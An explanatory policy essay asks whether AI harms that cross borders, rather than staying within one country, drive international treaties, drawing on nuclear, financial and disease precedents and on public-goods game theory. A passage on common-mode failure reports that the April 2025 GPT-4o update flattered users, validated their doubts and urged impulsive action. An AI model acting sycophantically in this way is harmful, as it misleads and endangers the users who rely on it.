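# Transboundary versus domestically contained AI harms as drivers of international rules

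## What it means for a harm to cross a border, and what counts as an international rule

International rules on dangerous technologies often follow disasters, but some disasters lead only to national law. A common explanation is that states will bind themselves to each other only when the harm reaches other countries. The standard example is nuclear power. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, the United States overhauled its own nuclear regulation and no treaty followed. States adopted two conventions within five months of the 1986 explosion of a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, which sent fallout over Europe on the wind. Stephen Burns, an American nuclear regulator who worked on the response to both accidents, draws the same contrast in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 101* (2018) and calls Chernobyl clearly the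 bigger driver of change in international law.

If the contrast is a general rule, an artificial intelligence (AI) disaster whose victims all lived in one country would change that country's law and little else, however bad it was. Some analysts now expect a crisis to bring about the binding agreement that summits have not. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that rivalry between the United States and China makes such agreement close to impossible for now, but that an AI crisis could open a short window for it. Anyone planning for that window would want to know whether a crisis contained in one country could open it.

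### Three kinds of harm

A harm is contained when all its victims and damage are in the country where the failure happened, as when a bridge collapses. An AI example is a welfare office whose domestically built risk-scoring model wrongly stops payments to that country's residents.

Spillover is harm that starts in one state and lands in another, as when a factory dumps waste into a river just upstream of a border. An obvious AI example is cyber-espionage, in which a government's hackers use AI tools to break into computers abroad. The source state is where the harmful activity takes place, or where its operator or developer is based, and the victim state is where the harm lands. Economists would call the river pollution an externality, a harm that falls on people who have no say in the activity. The border makes the problem worse because people downstream cannot vote in the upstream state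 and often cannot sue there either. "Transboundary harm" ordinarily means the same thing as spillover, though lawyers often keep the term for physical damage.

Common-mode harm, which is less familiar, occurs when the same product fails in the same way in many countries at once, and nothing passes from one country to another. If a car with bad brakes is sold on five continents, each crash is local, and the only link between them is the design. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) provides an AI example, citing figures from OpenAI that around 500,000 weekly users of its chatbot, ChatGPT, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Any harm from the conversations falls on the person having them, wherever that person is.

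AI is unusually prone to this third kind. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a small number of models that underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education and affect billions of people, so that one fault can appear in every application built on the same model. They add that separately developed models may share weaknesses because they seem to process information in similar ways. If so, common-mode harm may occur even across products built on different models.

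Real incidents combine these kinds of harm. In the Grok case, people used a chatbot to produce sexualised images of others without their consent, at a peak rate that Gomez and colleagues estimate at about 6,700 an hour. This was common-mode harm because the same product was failing in the same way everywhere, but there could also be spillover, since an image made in one country can hurt a person in another.

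Gomez and colleagues wanted to know which AI incidents call for an international response, and their tests show how much turns on the distinction. Of their eight criteria, three bear directly on borders:

- whether containing the incident takes international coordination;
- whether permanent damage in one jurisdiction has effects further on in others;
- whether a near miss has revealed a flaw that affects other systems or jurisdictions.

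The first two fit spillover best. The last requires only a shared flaw, and nothing has to travel. When the framework was applied to ten incidents, five qualified for international escalation, two for a lower-level alert and three for no international response. The five included a state-sponsored espionage campaign and the psychological harm to chatbot users. The chatbot case exposed a problem, because a harm that is continuous and worldwide always meets the cross-border tests, so the tests cannot show when to escalate it.

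### What exactly crosses

People say a harm "crossed a border" when the damage, the product, the firm's ownership or the actor did. At Chernobyl only the damage crossed, because the reactor was Soviet-designed and state-run, and its operators were on Soviet soil. If a chemical plant with a foreign parent company poisons only its neighbours, ownership crosses a border but the damage does not. A hacker in one state can also use an AI model from a second against targets in a third.

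*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives two examples that show how an AI system's developer and the people it harms can be in different countries. In the first, an Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI, an American company, for defamation after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal. In the second, which is hypothetical, a Southeast Asian firm builds a medical chatbot on an open model from the American company Meta, and the chatbot gives local patients wrong advice. The patients and the firm are in the same country, and the only foreign element is the model, which neither of them made.

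Tran treats both as cross-border harm, defined as any harm whose impact, scale or causal chain extends beyond one state. That definition suits Tran's question of who should compensate whom and under which country's law, but it is too broad for studying what moves states to make treaties. According to Bengio and colleagues, the United States produced 64.5% of the notable AI models of 2024 and China another 24.2%. If a foreign model anywhere in the causal chain is enough to make a harm cross-border, then a large share of the AI harm in every other country is cross-border by definition, and too few contained cases remain to compare.

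A narrower convention works better. Under it, a product fails where someone uses it, and the kind of harm depends on where the damage spreads from there. A car with bad brakes, for example, fails on the road, not in the factory. On this reading, the mayor suffered a contained harm from a foreign product. If the chatbot produced false criminal allegations about people in thirty countries, the harm would be common-mode. This convention is a choice, and one could reasonably say that a model running in a distant data centre fails there instead. The other three crossings still matter, because where the product comes from and who owns the firm largely determine which government can order a fix.

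A further complication is that alarm can cross borders even when the damage does not. The harm from the Three Mile Island accident was contained by any reasonable standard. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* puts the average extra dose to the two million people around the plant at about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. Yet the think tank CNAS (2025) cites a statistical analysis that associates the accident with a 72% decline in reactor construction worldwide.

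### A ladder of outcomes

States can respond to a harm in many ways short of a treaty. The list below orders them roughly by how far they commit states to one another.

1. National law, the binding rules of one state. These can have a long reach. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* argues that a British law on the most advanced AI has to be international in scope, because the companies are scattered around the world and both models and their effects travel easily.
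2. Regional law, the binding law of a body such as the European Union, which also reaches foreign firms that sell there. The EU's AI Act, with its duty to report serious incidents, is the main AI example.
3. Soft law: guidelines, declarations and standards that states adopt without a legal obligation to follow them. Basel III, the set of capital standards for banks that followed the financial crisis of 2007–08, belongs here until a country writes it into its own law.
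4. Technical networks, in which regulators and experts pool data, inspect one another's facilities or coordinate supervision. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, runs one jointly with the OECD's nuclear agency, for reports of incidents at reactors.
5. Treaties, also called conventions, which are written agreements that bind the states that join them. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* page lists 136 parties to one of the two 1986 agreements, which covers only accidents whose release could matter for safety in another state.

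A binding treaty, the strongest kind of international rule, already covers AI. The Council of Europe (2026), a human rights organisation separate from the EU, describes its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. It counted 21 signatories in June 2026 and announced that the EU had ratified the convention in May.

The order of the rungs does not indicate how much a rule changes behaviour. EU law can bind a company far more tightly than a treaty binds a government. Burns recounts, for example, critics' complaint that the wording of the 1986 nuclear conventions lets each state decide for itself how to comply. Regional law is also hard to classify as international or domestic, because several states make it together but it then operates inside each of them much as domestic law does.

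Counting only treaties would prejudge the answer, because it would leave out international responses to both contained and cross-border harms. No convention followed Three Mile Island, but Burns lists several other international responses: a 1983 OECD recommendation on incident reporting, a programme of international safety inspections, and two sets of IAEA guidelines on emergency assistance and the exchange of information. Negotiators in 1986 used the guidelines as a starting text. If these responses were left out, the accident would appear to confirm that contained harm leads only to national rules. The financial crisis crossed dozens of borders and, according to Wilkinson and colleagues, produced the Financial Stability Board (a body that coordinates financial regulators) and Basel III, which most major financial jurisdictions follow. Neither is a treaty, so counting only treaties would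 suggest that states had failed to respond.

Counting everything would be no better, since some committee issues guidelines after almost any disaster. It is more useful to record the strongest kind of rule that states agreed to and how good the evidence is that the harm led them to agree to it.

### A hypothesis in two parts

The nuclear contrast suggests a rule with two parts. Contained harm yields only national rules, and cross-border harm yields treaties.

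The two parts of the hypothesis can fail separately. A contained disaster that led to an international rule would disprove the first part, because it would show that a border crossing is not necessary. A spillover that led to no treaty would disprove the second, because it would show that a crossing is not sufficient. Most outcomes in the middle of the ladder count against the hypothesis in either case, since soft law is more than the first part allows after a contained harm and less than the second part predicts after a spillover. The hypothesis makes no clear prediction about common-mode harm, which occurs in many countries without crossing from one into another, and this is a large gap given how AI products reach their users.

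A state that can fix a problem alone has little reason to accept the drawbacks of international coordination. Bengio and colleagues list among these some loss of sovereignty, less room for countries to experiment with different rules, and long negotiations between governments that want different things. But a state may be unable to fix a problem alone for reasons other than spillover. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, 2024) starts from the premise that not every AI issue needs cooperation between states, and names four factors that push states towards it: cross-border externalities; regulatory arbitrage, where firms move to wherever the rules are loosest; uneven capacity to govern; and interoperability, the need for one country's standards to work with another's. The last three can arise without any damage crossing a border.

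The Council of Europe's convention does not fit well with the first part of the hypothesis. It aims to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which largely concerns how people are treated inside their own countries. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page shows signatures from September 2024, and no cross-border AI disaster preceded them. The convention is a weak counterexample, because the hypothesis concerns how states respond to a harm and this treaty was not a response to any single harm. Still, it shows that states will sometimes sign a binding agreement about AI for reasons that have little to do with cross-border harm.

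Three competing views try to explain the pattern, to the extent there is one. The first is that treaties arise when harm spills across borders, because a victim state cannot protect itself by changing its own law. The second is that a single product used everywhere is enough to prompt international rules, because every government then faces the same fault and gains from a common answer. The third is that the location of the damage matters less than who has bargaining power and which institutions already exist to turn alarm into rules.

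The historical record makes it difficult to choose between them, because the cases are few and differ in much besides borders. Chernobyl killed 28 people within about three months and Three Mile Island had no detectable health effects, so the size of the disaster could explain the two conventions as well as the cross-border fallout does. So could anger at the Soviet government for not telling its neighbours, or the guidelines the IAEA already had. Those guidelines came out of the response to Three Mile Island, so the two accidents are not independent cases, and governments in 1986 could draw on the experience of 1979. The record is also biased, because histories of treaties rarely cover harms that crossed a border and led to no rules. Wilkinson and colleagues concede that not every crisis changes how states govern.

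If the hypothesis is a strict law, one good counterexample to either part refutes that part. If it is only a tendency, a comparison of half a dozen disasters, picked because people remember them, cannot show how strong it is.

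## The view that treaties follow harm that spills over a border

Economists explain agreements on pollution, disease and similar problems by asking who pays to prevent a harm and who benefits. On this view, a state that would both pay and benefit has reason to act alone. If one state would pay and people across the border would benefit, the first state has too little reason to act, so the two states need an agreement.

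### A worked example

Suppose an AI system in one country causes an expected harm of $100 million, meaning the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. Safeguards costing $60 million would prevent all of it. If all the harm is domestic, a government that requires the safeguards leaves its country $40 million better off. It needs no help from abroad, and other governments have nothing to negotiate about.

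Now suppose 70 of the 100 in losses falls abroad. The safeguards still cost 60 but save the source state only 30, so a government that counts only its own residents' losses will not require them. The countries as a group are worse off without the safeguards, which are still worth 40 more than they cost. A payment from the victims to the source state can fix this. The source state loses 30 by acting, so it will accept anything above 30, and the victims will pay anything below the 70 they stand to lose. A payment of 50 leaves each side 20 better off.

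If the harm runs both ways, a treaty can trade one promise for another, with no payment between the states. Suppose two states each run such a system, and each system does 30 of harm at home and 70 in the other state. If safeguards cost each state 60, both gain 40 when both install them. A state that acts alone loses 30, while its neighbour gains 70 without doing anything. This is a prisoner's dilemma because each state does better by not acting, whatever the other does, but if neither acts, both are worse off than if both had. The economist Scott Barrett, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), gives the example of the United States and Canada cleaning up the Great Lakes, where each promises to cut pollution only as long as the other does.

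A government can order polluters within its borders to stop. No authority has that power over states, so a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning its members must prefer keeping it to breaking it.

The example can be put more generally. Call the harm at home D, the harm abroad F and the cost of preventing both C. The source state acts alone if D is greater than C. A treaty has something to add only when

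D < C < D + F.

If the total harm is 100 and safeguards cost 60, the source state needs outside inducement only when more than 40 of the harm falls abroad. If safeguards cost only 20, that threshold rises to 80. So even in theory, spillover is not sufficient for a treaty. A country that would itself suffer badly from an AI catastrophe may have enough reason to regulate its own developers, no matter how much other countries would also suffer.

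The quantities in the formula are also expected future harms, so a past disaster matters only because it changes what governments expect. If they had put the total expected harm at 50, safeguards costing 60 would have seemed wasteful even to all the countries together. An accident that raised the estimate to 100, with 70 of it abroad, would make a deal worthwhile. That accident could have been contained within one country, as long as it persuaded governments that the next one might not be. The economic argument therefore supports only the narrow claim that a disaster will not lead to a treaty if neither it nor anything like it threatens people abroad. It doesn't support the broader claim that contained disasters lead only to national law.

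This view assumes that states know how much harm crosses each border, but with acid rain, for example, they had to work out whose pollution was landing where.

### How national efforts combine

With more than two states, it also matters whose efforts count. Protection from a cross-border harm is often a public good, meaning that one country can benefit without leaving less for the others, and no country can be excluded. States are then tempted to free-ride on others' efforts. The strength of this temptation depends on the aggregation technology, which is the way national efforts combine into one result.

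Economists had usually assumed that efforts add up. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) described two alternatives. In one, the result depends on the smallest effort, and in the other, on the largest. Barrett's *Why cooperate?* (2007) gives each of these three forms its own chapter, and the economist Todd Sandler has studied how such differences affect cooperation within regions. A fourth form, the threshold, covers projects that achieve nothing until contributions reach a certain total. In the table, x₁ to xₙ are the efforts of n states and Q is the resulting protection.

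| Form | Formula | Free riding | States needed | Does a treaty enforce itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Q = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | Strong | Enough to make joint action pay | Only with few members |
| Weakest link | Q = min(x₁, …, xₙ) | None, if every state values protection enough | All | Yes, once states trust each other to act |
| Best shot | Q = max(x₁, …, xₙ) | Strong, since one effort serves everyone | One | No treaty needed if one state gains enough |
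| Threshold | Q = 1 if x₁ + … + xₙ ≥ T, otherwise 0 | Weak, if every contribution is essential | Enough to reach T | Yes, if nobody else would fill a gap |

Some harms depend on the sum of what all states do. Greenhouse gases are the usual example, since a tonne does the same damage wherever it is emitted. Suppose each of ten states can adopt a safeguard that costs it 35 and prevents a harm of 10 to each of the ten. If all ten adopt it, each gains 100 − 35 = 65. A state that drops out while the other nine continue gains 90. The nine could threaten to stop too, but nobody will believe them because they still gain 55 each by continuing.

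The treaty is stable only when it is so small that one departure would end it, which here means four members. Each member gains 5. If one left, the other three would lose 5 each by continuing, so they would stop, and the state that left would lose its gain of 5. The six outsiders gain 40 each without doing anything. Together, the ten states gain 260 out of a possible 650. Theorists call a treaty internally stable if no member would gain by leaving. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* applies this test, which comes from research on environmental treaties, to cooperation against disease.

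Barrett's 2006 chapter gives the general reason for this pessimism. A threatened punishment has to hurt the state that breaks the agreement, and the other members have to be willing to carry it out. But harsher punishments also hurt the punishers more, and the more members a treaty has, the more they lose by suspending it. Deterrence therefore often works between two states but mostly fails among a hundred. When the United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, other countries went ahead without it. Industry can weaken a treaty further by moving to countries that did not join, which raises pollution there as it falls in member countries.

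In a weakest-link problem, every state gets only the level of protection of the least protected state. Disease eradication is an example, because a disease that survives in even one country is not eradicated. Suppose each step of protection costs a state 6, and each step in the shared level is worth 10 to it. If all the others are at step five, a state that joins them gains 50 − 30 = 20. Stopping at four would leave it with 40 − 24 = 16, and going on to six would leave it with 50 − 36 = 14, so it has no reason to free-ride.

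But this also works at lower levels. If one state stays at step one, no other state gains by going further, so all of them can get stuck there. They need assurance about each other more than they need punishment. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian analyzes a similar model and finds that if the parties act in turn and can see what the others have done, they reach the best possible outcome. So a state that visibly goes first can lead the others to go further too. In the sum case, going first can backfire because the first mover may be able to do nothing and leave the work to the others.

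Cooperation is harder when states value protection differently. A state that values each step at only 5 will not pay 6 for it, and its inaction makes everyone else's effort worthless. But the other nine would gain 4 each from every step, or 36 in all, and need to give the reluctant state only a little more than 1. Aid is therefore likely to work better than sanctions. Barrett doubts that a treaty is the right tool here, because states normally have to opt in to one and a weakest-link problem requires every state to take part. Under the World Health Organization's constitution, by contrast, regulations that its assembly adopts bind every member that doesn't explicitly reject them.

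Smallpox eradication shows both the promise and the limits of this form. Rich countries had eliminated the disease at home but had to keep vaccinating while it existed elsewhere. According to figures Barrett takes from a history of the programme, about $100 million in international assistance over roughly ten years saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. He puts the ratio of benefits to costs at 459 to 1. He also concludes that eradication was a matter of coordination, because each country had enough reason to eliminate the disease once the others had done so. Even so, the programme nearly failed. Some poor countries lacked the means to eliminate the disease, and voluntary contributions from abroad were, in Barrett's word, miserly.

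Hirshleifer thought people behave so unselfishly in disasters because a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty, as in a weakest-link situation. If governments react the same way, a disaster could briefly make states more willing to cooperate than their ordinary calculations would suggest. Governments may well not react this way, because Hirshleifer was describing people facing a common danger, and most governments negotiate after the danger has passed.

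In a **best-shot** problem, one successful effort is enough for everyone, as with a vaccine or a system for deflecting asteroids. Suppose a discovery costs 60 and is worth 80 to the largest of five states and 20 to each of the others. The largest state pays, the rest benefit for free, and no treaty is necessary. If the discovery is worth only 50 to the largest state, no state will pay for it alone, although it is worth 130 to the five together. An agreement between the largest state and one other would be enough, since the discovery is worth 70 to the two of them, which is more than it costs.

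Barrett regards some best-shot goods as easy to supply, because one state may want them badly enough to pay the whole cost, as happened with polio vaccines in the United States. Hirshleifer finds that best-shot goods fall further short of the ideal amount than goods whose supply is the sum of all contributions. The two claims are compatible, because the supply of a best-shot good depends on whether any one state has a large enough stake in it. Rich countries had little stake in vaccines for tropical diseases, and Barrett reports that those diseases received little research money.

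A large scientific facility is a threshold project, because it is useless when half built. If five states would each gain 30 from a project costing 100, they can pay 20 each and come out 10 ahead. If one state withdraws, the others' payments total only 80, the project collapses, and the state that withdrew loses its own net gain of 10. The agreement is self-enforcing as long as the others won't cover the gap. But they might cover it, because four states paying 25 each would still gain 5 each, and a state that expects this has a reason to hold out.

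For a problem of the sum kind, negotiators can write a treaty whose obligations begin only after a certain number of states have joined. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, did something similar. Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's *Why Cooperate?*, explains that the protocol imposed trade sanctions on states that refused to comply once a quorum had signed. This gave states that joined early some assurance that others would follow, and it made staying out expensive.

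Some laboratory evidence supports the theory. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted that free riding would be lowest in weakest-link games and highest in best-shot games, and their results strongly confirmed this. People playing for small stakes are a poor stand-in for governments, which answer to voters and industries, but the results suggest that the differences between the forms exist in people's behaviour as well as in the mathematical models.

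### Which form fits AI safeguards

AI safeguards take different forms. Stopping AI-enabled fraud is probably closest to the sum case, since each country that shuts down some of the fraudsters on its territory reduces total fraud by that much. A method for detecting dangerous behaviour in AI models is a best shot, because one country can develop and publish it for everyone.

The weakest-link form fits best when a dangerous capability is easy to copy. If nine states forbid the release of a model that would help an amateur make a biological weapon but a tenth allows it, people in all ten can download the model. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with such weapons. These safeguards lose much of their value if someone elsewhere publishes an equally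 capable model without them. They also depend largely on the companies' goodwill, since most risk management in the industry was still voluntary in early 2026 and only a few jurisdictions had begun to write parts of it into law.

A pure weakest-link problem would be fairly favourable, because no state would gain by being lax. AI is less so, since a state with loose rules may attract developers. In the earlier example, a state gained 20 at step five and would have gained only 16 by stopping at four. If stopping at four also brought it 5 from AI business that would otherwise have gone elsewhere, it would gain 21 and undercut the other states, which would face the same temptation. Protection would then require every state to take part, but each would have a reason not to.

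How bad this is depends on how many countries have someone who can build or host a dangerous model, because only those countries can be the weakest link. Most notable models come from the United States and China, and Barrett's argument about punishment is much more encouraging for two states than for a hundred. That advantage will shrink if the ability to build such models spreads. Varian shows that when the parties' costs differ, a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as more parties join, since any newcomer may be the weakest link. This is a reason to reach an agreement early, while few states need to be in it.

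States might also give up on prevention and protect themselves. Barrett expects that countries will tend to spend less on preventing bioterrorism and more on defences such as vaccine stockpiles, because each country gets only a fraction of the benefit from preventing an attack and cannot rely on others to stop one. If governments treat AI the same way, a serious cross-border incident could lead to better national defences rather than a treaty.

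### Copying a leader without a treaty

Spillover can also lead to common rules without a treaty. The political scientist Beth Simmons studied how this happened in finance in the 1980s and 1990s, when the United States and the United Kingdom dominated the world's markets. *The International Politics of Harmonization* (Simmons 2001) starts with a dominant financial centre, chiefly the United States, changing its rules for domestic reasons. What happens next depends on whether other countries gain by copying the new rules and whether the leader suffers if they don't.

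| | Others gain by copying | Others gain by going their own way |
|---|---|---|
| **The leader suffers if they differ** | Bank capital: markets spread the rules and an international body helps | Money laundering: the leader applies pressure through an international body |
| **The leader suffers little** | Accounting standards: markets spread the rules | Sharing information on securities fraud: deals between pairs of regulators |

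Rules on bank capital, the cushion that a bank must hold against losses, spread quickly. An American and British agreement led the central banks of the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, to adopt common guidelines in December 1987, the forerunners of Basel III. By 1994, all 129 countries in a survey had some kind of capital requirement, and 92% reported using a similar method. Most had not taken part in the negotiations and had no obligation to follow the guidelines. They copied the rules because banks from a country with weaker ones risked looking like unsafe partners.

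With money laundering, by contrast, strict American reporting rules made banking secrecy elsewhere more valuable, so other countries had a reason not to copy them. In 1986 the United States was still the only country that had made laundering a crime. Congress then authorised the president to cut uncooperative foreign banks off from the American clearing system, but the threat had little effect. In 1989 the OECD countries set up the Financial Action Task Force, which reviews its members' laws and publicly names countries that refuse to cooperate. Turkey changed its law under this pressure, but Simmons described the overall convergence as hard-fought and far from complete. Countries that shelter cybercriminals create a similar problem.

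In the bottom row of the table, the leader applies less pressure. When the German carmaker Daimler-Benz restated its 1993 accounts under American rules in order to list its shares in New York, a profit of 615 million marks became a loss of 1.8 billion. Other European firms adopted American or similar international standards anyway, because they wanted access to American investors. Simmons admits that information sharing fits the theory least well, since regulators made far more agreements than the theory predicted. Regulators had mostly made agreements in pairs until the collapse of Barings, a British bank, in 1995 convinced them that missing information could endanger the whole financial system. The following year, dozens of exchanges and regulators signed wider agreements. Cooperation broadened as the expected spillover grew, even though the collapse had no systemic consequences. This is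 some evidence that fear of a future disaster affects cooperation more than the actual spread of the last one.

Strict AI rules could attract business or drive it away. A hospital choosing a diagnostic system may well prefer a supplier from a country with strict testing, in which case other countries would copy the strict rules, as they did with bank capital. A criminal who wants a model that will help with fraud prefers a supplier from a country with lax rules, so rules against misuse look more like those on money laundering. The comparison with finance needs care, because few industries are as concentrated as finance was when the bank capital rules spread. Copying also requires a leader with rules to copy, and Simmons takes the leader's decision to regulate as given.

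In the worked example, the victims pay the source state and both sides gain. But Simmons found that smaller countries often adjusted to American decisions because the alternatives were worse, and that some would have preferred no new rules at all. A powerful victim doesn't have to pay 50 for safeguards if it can credibly threaten the source state with a loss of more than 30. The joint gain is still 40, but the source state is worse off than before. The harms most likely to produce common rules would then be those that affect powerful states, which the simple model does not predict.

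### When cooperation is needed and when it happens

The main objection to the model is that it shows when states need to cooperate, but not when they do. Some spillovers have produced little action. Drug resistance is a weakest-link problem in which careless use of antibiotics in any country can breed strains that spread to all the others. Barrett wrote in 2006 that existing methods could stop resistance but that very little was being done. When severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) broke out in China in 2002, the authorities kept it secret and the disease spread around the world. They had no legal duty to report it, because the international rules then covered only plague, cholera and yellow fever. States revised the rules soon after SARS, which fits the theory better, but the need was not new, because they had known for centuries that other diseases also cross borders.

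Ozone depletion and climate change both depend on the combined emissions of all countries, and both cross every border, yet the Montreal Protocol succeeded and the Kyoto Protocol did not. Barrett attributes this to Montreal's better design. Anomaly calls that explanation plausible but incomplete, because it doesn't explain why negotiators wrote two such different treaties. His answer is that ozone-destroying chemicals had cheap substitutes and fossil fuels did not, that Kyoto's energy costs would have hurt the poor most, and that energy companies lobbied against it.

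A defender of the model can accept most of this, because the price of substitutes is the cost C in the formula. In the worked example, if safeguards cost 25 instead of 60, the source state would install them to save its own 30, and no treaty would be necessary. Besides identifying a need for a treaty, the model predicts that agreement will be easier where prevention is cheap, where few states must take part, or where one of them gains enough to pay most of the cost. Lobbying is a more serious problem, because the model treats each state as a single actor that adds up its residents' gains and losses. A government influenced by its AI companies might refuse to spend 60 even if all 100 of the harm fell on its own people.

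The problem with this reply is that the theory will fit any outcome if its defenders may add new gains and losses whenever a prediction fails. Barrett counts the protection of human rights as a global public good, on the grounds that knowing about abuses elsewhere hurts people everywhere. Anomaly objects that on this reasoning, covering up a massacre would be as good as preventing it, and cheaper. If distress at the news counted as spillover, hardly any disasters would count as contained, so there would be few to compare. Simmons concedes that even in finance, it is hard to specify in advance how costly an externality will be.

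A fair test would therefore count only material damage and use what governments believed before they negotiated to estimate the costs and who would bear them. Cross-border harms that led to no treaty would be weak evidence against the theory, since it allows for many. A treaty about a danger that governments never expected to cross a border would be much stronger evidence against it, because each state would have had reason to act alone or no reason to act.

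## The view that one product used everywhere is enough

On the common-mode view, governments whose hospitals all use the same diagnostic model have enough reason to cooperate, even if each country's errors hurt only its own patients, because whatever one government learns about the fault is useful to all the others. The usual examples from other industries are the drug thalidomide and the faulty CrowdStrike software update of 2024. The spillover view, by contrast, holds that states have no reason to make a treaty when no harm crosses their borders.

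### Twenty countries and one model

Suppose 20 countries each run an AI system that has a 1% chance of failing badly in any year. If the systems are independent, the chance that all of them fail in the same year is 0.01²⁰, or 1 in 10⁴⁰. If all 20 countries run the same model, and it fails either everywhere or nowhere, the chance is 1%.

| | Independent systems | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected national failures a year | 0.2 | 0.2 |
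| Chance that at least one country fails | 18.2% | 1% |
| Chance that three or more fail | 0.1% | 1% |
| Chance that all 20 fail | 1 in 10⁴⁰ | 1% |

A government that looks only at its own risk has no reason to care which case it is in, since its risk is 1% either way. The shared model also produces fewer bad years, so it is unclear why sharing a model would make governments cooperate.

Simultaneous failures may do more harm than separate ones because countries can't help each other as much when all are in trouble. Suppose 20 countries each have a 1% chance of a failure each year. A failure causes a country a loss of 10 when others can lend it engineers or take its patients, and 30 when all fail at once. The group's expected yearly loss is then about 0.2 × 10 = 2 with independent systems and 0.01 × 20 × 30 = 6 with a shared model. If the loss per failure is always 10, the expected loss is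 2 in both cases, and failing together is no worse. If countries do rely on each other's help, adopting the popular model also has a kind of spillover, because it makes a country less useful to the others in an emergency.

A better reason is that one test can serve everyone. Suppose a failure costs each country 100, so each expects to lose 1 a year, and a yearly test costing 6 would reliably catch the fault in time. No country would pay 6 to save 1. If all 20 countries run the same model, they can share one test for 0.3 each and save 20 between them. If they run 20 different systems, they would need 20 tests, which would cost 120 and still save only 20. Each country faces the same risk in both cases, but cooperation is worth the cost only when they share the model.

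Timing may also matter politically, because a shared failure would have 20 governments looking for answers in the same week, while independent failures would alarm them one at a time. This is a guess about politics and doesn't follow from the arithmetic.

### How one model reaches every country

A language model's behaviour depends mainly on its weights, the numbers its developer sets by training it. A company can serve customers worldwide from copies of the same weights. The copies don't always give identical answers, because models usually generate text partly at random, but they make many of the same mistakes. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one model traded forecasts on 50 questions. Their errors overlapped so much that the ten were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and together they did no better than one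 copy alone.

Updates can spread a new fault within days. OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT then had 500 million users a week, "across every culture and context", according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

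OpenAI's checks had missed the problem. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. The new version did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. A government that relied on the company's tests would have missed the fault too.

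By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, a process that took about 24 hours. Central control spread the fault quickly, but it also let one company remove it for everyone without negotiations between governments. This works only while the developer runs the model itself. If people have downloaded the weights, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it.

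Other companies' products can also inherit a fault. Developers often fine-tune an existing model (train it further for a particular purpose) or distil it (train a smaller model to imitate its answers). *Model Maps* (2026) describes how distilled models can pick up behaviours of the original through a process called subliminal learning, and how an error in one model can affect the output of a system that combines several. In *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025) traced 109,211 models connected with applications on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found that 42.8% relied on other models.

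It is less clear how often faults spread this way. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) covers 16,977 models on Hugging Face that were flagged as vulnerable. Only 136 of them had served as the base for other fine-tuned models, but those 136 had 419 descendants. One of the 136, medalpaca-7b, a model built for medical use, had 32. Among the flagged models, 3,765 named a parent, and the parent was also flagged in only 57 cases. Most of the danger from inheritance therefore seems to come from a few popular models. The true numbers may be higher, since developers don't always declare what they built on.

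### Whether different models fail together

Countries could try to avoid common-mode harm by buying from different developers. Researchers have tested how much this would help in their work on algorithmic monoculture, a term borrowed from farming for many decision-makers using the same algorithm. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formalised the idea of monoculture in 2021. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker yet leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgments would, because the failures coincide.

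*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison, covering the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies.

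Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market similar to the example of the 20 countries. Each of 20 firms picked a model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been independent, an applicant's chance of getting no interviews would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. In the simulation, around 20% of applicants got none. Some of them may have been poor candidates, so the models' shared mistakes may not explain the whole gap.

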